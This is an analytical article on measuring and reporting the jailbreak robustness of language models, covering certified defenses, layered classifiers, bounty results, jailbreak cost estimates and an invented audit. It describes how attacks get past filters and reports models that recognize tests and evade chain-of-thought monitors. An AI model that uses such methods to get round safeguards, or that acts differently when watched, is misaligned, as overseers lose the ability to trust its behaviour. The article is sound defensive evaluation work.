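There is good evidence that models recognize tests. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that researchers were testing it, and told them it would prefer that they were honest about it. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), stated that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the report, adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it.

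Researchers often look for this awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When that reasoning is about how the model will be graded or rewarded, OpenAI calls it "verbalized metagaming". Apollo Research warns that such reasoning may not stay visible as training continues. Counting the cases in which a model mentions a test therefore gives only a minimum for how often it is aware of one. This is more of a concern because, in some tests in the GPT-6.2 report, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

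OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a note that observing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

It is less clear how much a model's ability to recognize tests affects jailbreak results. A real jailbreak also looks suspicious, and a model that refuses because a prompt looks like an attack is doing what its developers want. The measured rate is misleading only if the model can distinguish an evaluator's attack from a criminal's. A model might also comply more often in tests than in real use, if it infers that a harmful answer in a test would hurt nobody. The GPT-6.2 models recognized tests, yet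 OpenAI found that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

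## Attackers without a fixed limit, and defenses made of many layers

Researchers could compare image defenses because they had agreed on how much an attacker may change an image. Jailbreaks have no such limit, so researchers must describe the robustness of language models in other ways. Some prove that a defense resists a narrow class of changes to a prompt. Others estimate how many hours or dollars it takes to find a jailbreak when several layers of filters protect the model.

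### What the limit on pixel changes made possible

If two papers use the same test pictures and the same limit of 8/255, readers can compare their robust accuracies directly. Rando and colleagues call robustness within such a limit necessary but not sufficient for security.

The limit also makes proofs possible. A proof has to cover every input an attacker might use, so someone first has to say which inputs those are. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for a method that works with any classifier $f$. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer:

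$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P(f(x+\eta) = c), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the change is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies that get each label can't change much, however erratic $f$ is.

Suppose the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier with these probabilities would be easiest to fool. Even for that one, they proved, the answer stays the same for every change with an $\ell_2$ length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) below

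$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, then $R$ is about 0.64. The program has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

On ImageNet photos, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the right answer for 49% of test pictures against any change with a length below 0.5. Without an attack, the same classifier was right 67% of the time. At a length of 2, the best guarantee covered 19%. Both limits are small, since an attacker who may change every color value in a 224-by-224 picture by 8/255 can reach a length of about 12. But unlike a figure from an ordinary test, the 49% will hold against any future attack that stays within the limit.

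### What certificates for language models cover

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) notes that the text an attacker adds can be longer than the request itself. The researchers still obtained a proof by limiting how many tokens the attacker may add.

The erase-and-check method puts a filter in front of the model. To stop attacks that append text to a harmful request, it erases the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Appending at most $d$ tokens can't hide a request that the filter would flag on its own, because one of the shortened versions is the original request.

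The evaluator can therefore prove robustness by measuring only how well the filter recognizes requests with no attack added. A filter based on Llama 2 recognized 92% of the harmful requests in one collection, so erase-and-check will catch at least that share of them when an attacker adds any suffix of up to 20 tokens. It also accepted 97% of harmless prompts.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Defending against a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks. If the attacker may scatter 20 tokens through a prompt, bringing it to 100 tokens, the method has to try every way of erasing up to 20 of those 100, which takes more than $5 \times 10^{20}$ checks.

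The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the request. If an attacker turns the request into a story, or splits it into questions that each look harmless, erasing tokens doesn't restore the original wording. Rando and colleagues list role-play, long conversations and social engineering among the successful attacks on language models, and none of these consists of adding a few tokens.

SmoothLLM, another defense with a certificate, changes random characters in copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least some number $k$ of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds. In its tests with GCG and PAIR, attack success declined gradually as more characters changed, so the paper replaced the guarantee with a probability estimated from such attacks. Randomized smoothing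 for images assumes only a limit on the attack's size, whereas a certificate based on how past attacks behaved could fail against a new attack that behaves differently.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify a defense against attackers who change a limited number of tokens. They also report that the defense reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. This reduction was measured in tests rather than proved, so a better attack could succeed more often. The proof covers only attackers who stay within the token limit.

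### The case for studying smaller problems

Rando and colleagues argue that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers moved from classifiers to language models. Their position paper covers six research areas, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

Defining a jailbreak means deciding which attacks count. Asking a model to repeat harmful text the attacker supplied produces a harmful output but reveals no weakness. Researchers now also consider attackers who fine-tune a model or delete parts of it. Considering such attackers would have been pointless for image classifiers, since anyone can ruin a classifier by retraining it, but a damaged language model may still give harmful answers that are useful to the attacker.

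A principled solution is harder to find because no formula expresses harm and no search reliably finds the worst prompt, so defenders fall back on training against attacks they already know. Defenses are also harder to evaluate because companies update closed models without saying so, and other researchers can't repeat the test. The pixel-limit problem was simple and precisely defined by comparison, yet it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

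They propose that each paper state its purpose. If a paper studies real vulnerabilities, showing that an attack works can be valuable even when nobody can define "harm" exactly. If it aims at scientific understanding, it should study a smaller problem with a precise definition, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix.

The obvious objection is that real attackers don't respect such limits. A proof of robustness to 20 added tokens protects users against one type of attack, and criminals will use another. Robustness to a limited attack may not carry over to other attacks. It didn't for adversarially trained image models, which rotated pictures could still fool, or for R2D2.

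Rando and colleagues reply that researchers who can't solve a small, precise problem have little hope of solving the large, vague one. This is a good reason to compare methods on small problems, where any clear result is progress. But it gives no reason to expect a model that resists limited attacks to resist jailbreaks in general.

### Layers of filters

Another objection is that no single defense has to be robust, because companies surround their models with filters and monitoring, and an attacker has to get past all of them. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% get through. But attackers look for inputs that every layer misses, so in practice the mistakes are not independent.

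Researchers who beat filters in earlier tests had more information than most attackers would have. Carlini and Wagner had the weights of the image detectors they broke, and Nasr and colleagues could see each text filter's confidence score. An attacker who uses a company's chatbot usually learns only that something blocked the answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system, the best-documented layered defense. It has two filters, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. The filters are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

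Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent success to an error in the surrounding software that would have been as useful to a real attacker as a jailbreak, because it let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer.

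The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same research, reports that an improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also describes a public test in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal.

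The public test was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout. But the test also shows that thousands of hours without a successful attack are weak evidence that a defense will hold for the next few hundred.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get the model to write answers that looked harmless to a filter that checked them without the question. They replaced the separate filters with one that checks the question and answer together. To save computation, they then added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the full filter. In the final version, this first check uses the protected model's internal activity. A layered defense needs layers that make different mistakes, and this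 check's mistakes overlap less with the full filter's than a second text filter's do.

In these tests, a "high-risk" jailbreak answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
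| One filter for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| With a cheaper filter first | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The final version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so it didn't achieve its low jailbreak rate by blocking everything. But the counts are small. If the final version were no better than the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The rules and questions also changed between some of the tests. The zero for the third system covers only the bounty program. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

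The filters can also make successful attacks less useful. Cunningham and colleagues took two disguises that had got past the older filters and applied them to a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems protect users, but worry that such systems are too complex and secret for outsiders to test properly. Sharma and colleagues left details of their system out of their paper to protect it, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the system meets Kerckhoffs' principle.

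### Hours of expert work

The third objection to Rando and colleagues is that newer models are measurably harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has the clearest figures. The institute's testers looked for a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

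Part of this difference arose because the tester could reuse a public jailbreak on the older model but had to invent a new one for the newer model. The improvement also varied by type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the AI Security Institute, gives times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses.

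These results have impressed at least one skeptic, Adam Gleave, who heads the research nonprofit FAR.AI. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduces him as someone who until recently doubted that effective defenses were possible.

Rando and colleagues say that progress has been mostly in the average case rather than the worst case. The institute's results fit that description. The work needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, but the testers still found one in every system they examined.

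### A price instead of a distance

Attackers who can type anything may still have a limited budget. A company could claim that nobody will find a universal jailbreak for less than $10,000, and testers could try to disprove that claim.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured such prices for FAR.AI in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote a program to combine them. It tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, and an experienced tester chose another 500. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

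| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These averages divide total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first success:

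$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\left[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\right] \cdot \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \cdot r$$

The attacker tries each combination on $K_1 = 8$ requests and continues to the full test of $K = 103$ only if the combination passes this short test. Here $\bar{c}$ is the price of one attempt, $\bar{s}$ the share of combinations that pass the short test, $|V|$ the number of combinations, and $w_v$ the chance that combination $v$ passes both tests. The factor $r$ raises the cost if the successful combinations are nearly identical.

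Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of combinations pass the short test, 2% pass both tests, and $r$ is 1. Each combination takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the search costs about $87. In every area except biology, the estimates from the real data were $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. (FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, contradicts this by saying that a $58 attack on Grok worked in every area.) The judge may be part of the reason the search found none, because when people checked its decisions, it had missed a third of the real biological jailbreaks. At that rate, a combination that worked on every request would score about 67% and miss the 75% threshold. The judge's errors are less likely to explain the results for Claude and GPT, because people who read 200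 responses from earlier models in those families found no real jailbreaks.

For models where they found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. The figure is the same for biology on Grok as for everything on Claude, so it reflects the size of the search and can't rank the models that resisted it. It also applies only to this kind of search, which left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Those attacks work best against well-defended models.

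Unlike a distance, a price also depends on the attacker. The expert's combinations worked 12 times as often as random ones for Grok and 26 times as often for Gemini, so a skilled attacker would pay much less for computing. The estimates also leave out wages and the cost of building the program. The price of a jailbreak may fall as soon as someone publishes a better attack, whereas the meaning of a limit of 8/255 doesn't change over time.

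### When a high cost protects a model

Vision researchers didn't consider a defense robust just because it slowed attacks down. They counted the k-winners-take-all defense as broken even though the attack needed two million altered copies of each picture. This rule makes sense in that setting, because the attacker has a copy of the network and can search for as long as necessary without the defender learning of the failed attempts.

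A company that runs its own model can interfere with an attacker's search for a successful attack. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the company closes an account after 20 attempts that set off its filters. One account gives an attacker about a 2% chance of success, so the attacker needs about 50 accounts on average, which is a serious obstacle if each requires a verified identity. Even a simple limit of 50 attempts a day spreads a thousand attempts over 20 days and gives the company time to notice.

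Patching matters even more, because it limits how often a jailbreak can be used. If finding one costs $C$, each use costs $u$, and it works $N$ times before the company fixes it, the average cost per use is

$$\frac{C}{N} + u$$

With $C$ at $14,200, an attacker who can use the jailbreak only once pays the full price. If 10,000 people share the jailbreak, the cost is $1.42 each. A high search cost therefore protects a model only if the company finds and fixes jailbreaks quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

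DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows the effect of leaving known jailbreaks unpatched. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused every plainly worded request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. But a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model worked, unchanged, on all of these requests after about 15 minutes of effort. Two other jailbreaks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time. The testers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have blocked the public jailbreak.

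DeepSeek has also released the model's weights, and it can't patch the copies that people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can search for jailbreaks without limits or bans, as attackers of image models could, so the vision rule applies in full. They may not need a jailbreak, because the AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's learned refusals.

Attackers can also use an open model to prepare an attack on a closed one. If a jailbreak carries over, the company that runs the closed model sees only the successful attempt, so there are no earlier failures to trigger a ban or rate limit. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, only about 12% of the trials succeeded, but an attacker who can test many candidates in private needs just one that carries over.

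Attackers also don't have to break the best-defended model. Someone whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5, and if Grok is capable enough to help, Claude's safeguards have delayed the attacker by little more than the time it takes to switch. Strong safeguards matter most while only well-defended models have a dangerous ability. The AI Security Institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and others can prepare. In late 2025, it estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to eight months, which gives a rough idea of how long such a buffer might last.

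## How to state and test a robustness claim for a language model

Jailbreaks have no agreed limit like the 8/255 bound on pixel changes in images, so a developer who claims that a language model resists them has to state the conditions under which the claim holds.

### The parts of a complete claim

| Part | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The model, date and settings, and which filters and account controls were running | Users may have a different system from the one that testers attacked |
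| Requests | Their subjects and number, and how the testers chose them | Strong results on biology can hide weak ones on cyberattacks |
| Attacker's access and knowledge | Whether attackers have the weights, see the replies and know how the defense works | Readers may mistake a test with old prompts for an adaptive one |
| Attempts and budget | Tries per request, hours and money, and whether one successful attack is enough to count a request as broken | A low rate per attempt can look like a low risk |
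| Judge | What counts as success, who decides, and how often they err in each direction | The judge's mistakes look like robustness or like weakness |
| Over-refusal | The share of harmless requests on the same subjects that the model refuses | A model that refuses everything looks perfect |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran". The technical report by Timm and colleagues contains nearly everything needed to make this exact. For Claude Fable 5, the claim becomes:

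> In the week of July 13, 2026, testers sent jailbreaks to Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's own service, at a medium reasoning setting. They had no access to the weights and did not adapt any attack to the model's replies. They tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on each of 40 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Combinations that did well were then tried on more requests. None was universal, defined as succeeding on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five areas. Three automated checks scored each response. On four other models, these checks together missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. Over-refusal was not reported.

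The long version claims much less than the short one seems to. A jailbreak that worked on half the requests in an area would not have counted. The judge's errors also make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If a combination really works on a share $p$ of requests, and the judge errs at the same rates on every attack, the judge will report

$$0.764\,p + 0.023\,(1-p)$$

This reaches 75% only when $p$ is about 98%.

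### An invented audit

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer has trained a model, M, to refuse harmful requests, and runs it without filters. The developer picks 100 prompts at random from a large public collection of old jailbreaks and tries them on M. Each prompt asks for help with a different computer crime, and none of them works.

Let $p$ be the chance that a prompt drawn from this collection succeeds. The chance of seeing no successes in 100 draws is $(1-p)^{100}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

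$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 2.95\%$$

If none of $n$ prompts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is roughly $3/n$, so the developer would need almost 3,000 prompts without a success to claim a rate below 0.1%.

The calculation assumes independent draws. If the 100 prompts came from ten templates, and all the prompts from one template succeed or fail together, the developer has only ten independent results and the bound rises to 26%. Even with independent draws, the 3% bound applies only to prompts from the same collection. Testing more of them wouldn't extend it to other kinds of attack, such as a prompt that someone writes after watching M refuse.

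In an automated attack, the developer has a second language model rewrite each request up to 20 times, using M's replies to guide each new version. The attack succeeds on 6 of the 100 requests.

**Informed human testers.** Five outside experts each spend 40 hours on the same requests. The developer tells them how it trained M and shows them the automated attacker's near misses. They break 18 requests, three of which the automated attacker had already broken, so the total is now 21.

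**Positive control.** Nobody has yet checked whether the automated attacker can find a weakness known to exist. An engineer who isn't involved in the attacks fine-tunes a copy of M so that, for 20 of the requests, a certain way of asking produces a harmless code word. The attacker finds the code word for only 4 of the 20, so its failures on M were weak evidence that M is robust. The developer switches to a stronger attacking model and allows it 50 tries per request. This attacker finds the code word for 17 of the 20. On the real M, it breaks 14 requests, which brings the total broken to 26.

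**Repeated sampling.** M's answers vary from one run to the next. A prompt that works 2% of the time will usually fail a single try, but has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100. For each of the 74 unbroken requests, the developer sends the most promising failed prompt 100 more times, and nine more requests break. Resending the original 100 prompts would not tighten the 3% bound as new prompts would, because even ten thousand refusals of those 100 prompts would be little evidence about the rest of the collection.

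**Judge audit.** An automated judge has made all these decisions so far. People now read every flagged response for the 35 broken requests and find that, for eight requests, none of the responses contained real help. For each of the other 65 requests, they read the highest-scoring response that the judge had passed, and find that four of these were harmful. The number of broken requests is now 31.

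| Evidence so far | Requests broken | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100 old prompts | 0 | Fewer than about 3% of prompts from this collection work |
| Automated attacker | 6 | A program with 20 tries breaks at least 6% of the requests, according to the judge |
| Informed human testers | 21 | People and the program together break at least 21% |
| Positive control and a stronger attacker | 26 | At least 26%, using a program that finds most planted weaknesses |
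| Repeated sampling | 35 | At least 35% if attackers may resend a prompt |
| Judge audit | 31 | At least 31%, after people checked the successes and some of the failures |

The developer also sends M 500 harmless requests on the same subjects, and it refuses 42. The full claim is then:

> Attackers tested the March 3 version of Model M without filters. They knew how the developer had trained it and saw its replies, but did not have its weights. They tried to get its help with 100 requests about computer crime, using an automated attacker with up to 50 tries per request, 200 hours of expert work, and up to 100 repeats of promising prompts. They succeeded on 31 requests, and people read the responses counted as successes. M refused 8.4% of 500 harmless requests on the same subjects.

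The first result was correct. M does resist old prompts, and a developer who wanted to know only that could have stopped there.

### Outside testers and what they need to know

A developer can run the old prompts and the automated attacker in-house if someone else can inspect the code and logs. Outsiders need to carry out the human attacks and the judge audit, because the results depend on how hard the attackers try and how strictly the auditors read. A separate team inside the company could plant the weaknesses for the positive control, as long as the attackers don't learn what they are.

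*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains why testers may not try hard enough to get past a model's safeguards. Those who work for the developer or own shares in it may not want to delay a release, and any tester can get bored. The paper proposes hiring contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and paying them a bonus when they succeed. Members of the public would be paid only if they succeed. None of the testers should hold shares in the company. The developer should also avoid training the model on their attacks, except through its normal process for patching jailbreaks, because the model may otherwise learn to resist these testers in particular.

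Clymer and colleagues recommend telling testers at least as much about the safeguards as real attackers could find out. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, testers should know the whole design. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) came close to this when OpenAI gave it prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, models with certain guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal policy guidance. The testers could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and have some protections switched off to attack one part of the system at a time.

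This access is unusual. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. A claim should therefore list the access, information and time the testers had, since "external experts tested the model" could describe OpenAI's arrangement or a few hours with the public chatbot.

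### When a patch requires a new test

A robustness claim applies to one version of a system. It needs a new test after any change to the weights, the filters, or how strict the filters are. It also needs one when a stronger attack appears, even if the system hasn't changed.

After a patch, a developer should replay the jailbreaks that used to work and then run new attacks. OpenAI did both for GPT-6 Astra, using its latest attacking models to run new rounds of automated attacks. Old jailbreaks are a static attack set, so passing it shows only that the developer fixed the flaws it knew about. Sabre's designers changed their image defense after Carlini broke it, and Carlini then broke the changed versions too.

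New versions can also be worse. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A developer who assumed the older models' results applied to the new one would have missed this.

Frequent patching makes the test harder to design. Suppose a company patches jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on every request in the test before the company patches it, but a real attacker may need only a few answers a day. Clymer and colleagues suggest patching during the test after every few successful requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can make many variations of a known one, give each to a different tester, and measure how well patching works against them.

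### What to publish

The parts of a claim in the table above reveal almost nothing an attacker could use. A developer can publish the number of attempts, the judge's error rates and the success rate for each subject without publishing a working prompt. Timm and colleagues similarly left operational details out of their public report. They gave the developers an unredacted version before publication and offer it to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers.

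Carlini and colleagues would let a defender keep part of a defense secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. A filter's exact weights may meet both conditions if the developer can retrain the filter quickly. The defense's general design does not, so the developer should test the system as if attackers knew the design, even if it doesn't publish every detail.

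Outsiders also need somewhere to send the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic opened a program for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, with a draft scale for rating them from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers more than their existing tools, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use, or is easy to find. The rating depends on the date. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model discovers Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

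### Official guidance

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they should stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit who can use the system and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, and have third parties either produce it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
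5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

These steps overlap with much of the template, and UK AISI lists questions for developers to answer. The guidance is stricter than the template about what happens after release. Its examples of evidence include "static evaluations of safeguard behaviour on existing datasets", as well as human and automated attacks. In the invented audit, a developer who relied only on the static evaluation would have reported zero.

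*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, recommends that developers publish how often safeguards block harmless prompts, how easily people can bypass them, and how capable the model is once they do. It also recommends separate results for each major deployment, because companies offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. According to the report, there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work.

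### Safety cases

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know more than that a jailbreak takes 40 hours. A safety case is meant to connect that result to the decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes arguing that a model isn't capable enough to cause the harm from arguing that the safeguards around a capable model are sufficient.

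Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of the latter for an imaginary developer. Its central claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm by more than a set amount. Testers measure how long it takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and a model of attackers' behavior turns this delay into an estimate of risk:

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of people who try to cause the harm each year, $D$ the damage if one succeeds, $f(t)$ the distribution of how long they keep trying, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. Safeguards shift $p(t)$ to the right. If an attacker reaches a given chance of success after 30 days with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 40, they reach the same chance after 70 days. Attackers who give up between day 30 and day 70 no longer reach that chance. The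 developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

A company can act on the estimate, which it can't do with a success rate. If the estimate approaches the agreed threshold, the imaginary developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month would have been enough.

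Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers novices with less than $30,000, not experts or governments, and it works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. The safety case also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, partly because models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably. Later models recognize tests more often, so a developer would now need better evidence for that assumption. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, wants AI safety cases to borrow more of the theory and methods of other safety-critical industries.

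### Practice in 2026

Anthropic's testing of Claude Fable 5 meets several parts of the standard. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. According to SC Media, the model's system card describes a public bounty program with about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked on particular, simpler tasks.

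The bound for zero successes also applies to hours of testing. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, then finding none in 1,000 hours rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one every 330 hours. This is useful but far from proof that no such jailbreak exists. The rate may also rise as attackers learn or new methods appear.

Another test lasted 20 hours and used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with Fable's safeguards. It is evidence about the safeguards but not about Fable's own refusals, so the claim should specify which combination of model and safeguards the testers attacked.

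The system card also covers adaptive prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes an attack success rate of 0.41% for coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. How robust the model is depends on what the rate measures. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts, the model is much more robust.

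Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to resolve unless the developer has defined beforehand what counts as a successful jailbreak. Quartz reported that Anthropic later acknowledged the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. For Fable 5.1, the company reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest level on the company's draft scale, so this statement does not rule out jailbreaks one level below.

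A robustness claim should also cover the defense's effect on ordinary users. Anthropic admits that Fable 5's filters deliberately block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and that many users have complained. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Reporting both results together is good practice, because a developer can easily improve one by making the other worse.

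OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on that set. To judge how well Astra would resist attackers, a reader would need to know whether anyone designed the jailbreaks for Astra, how many tries each request got, and how often the judge was wrong.
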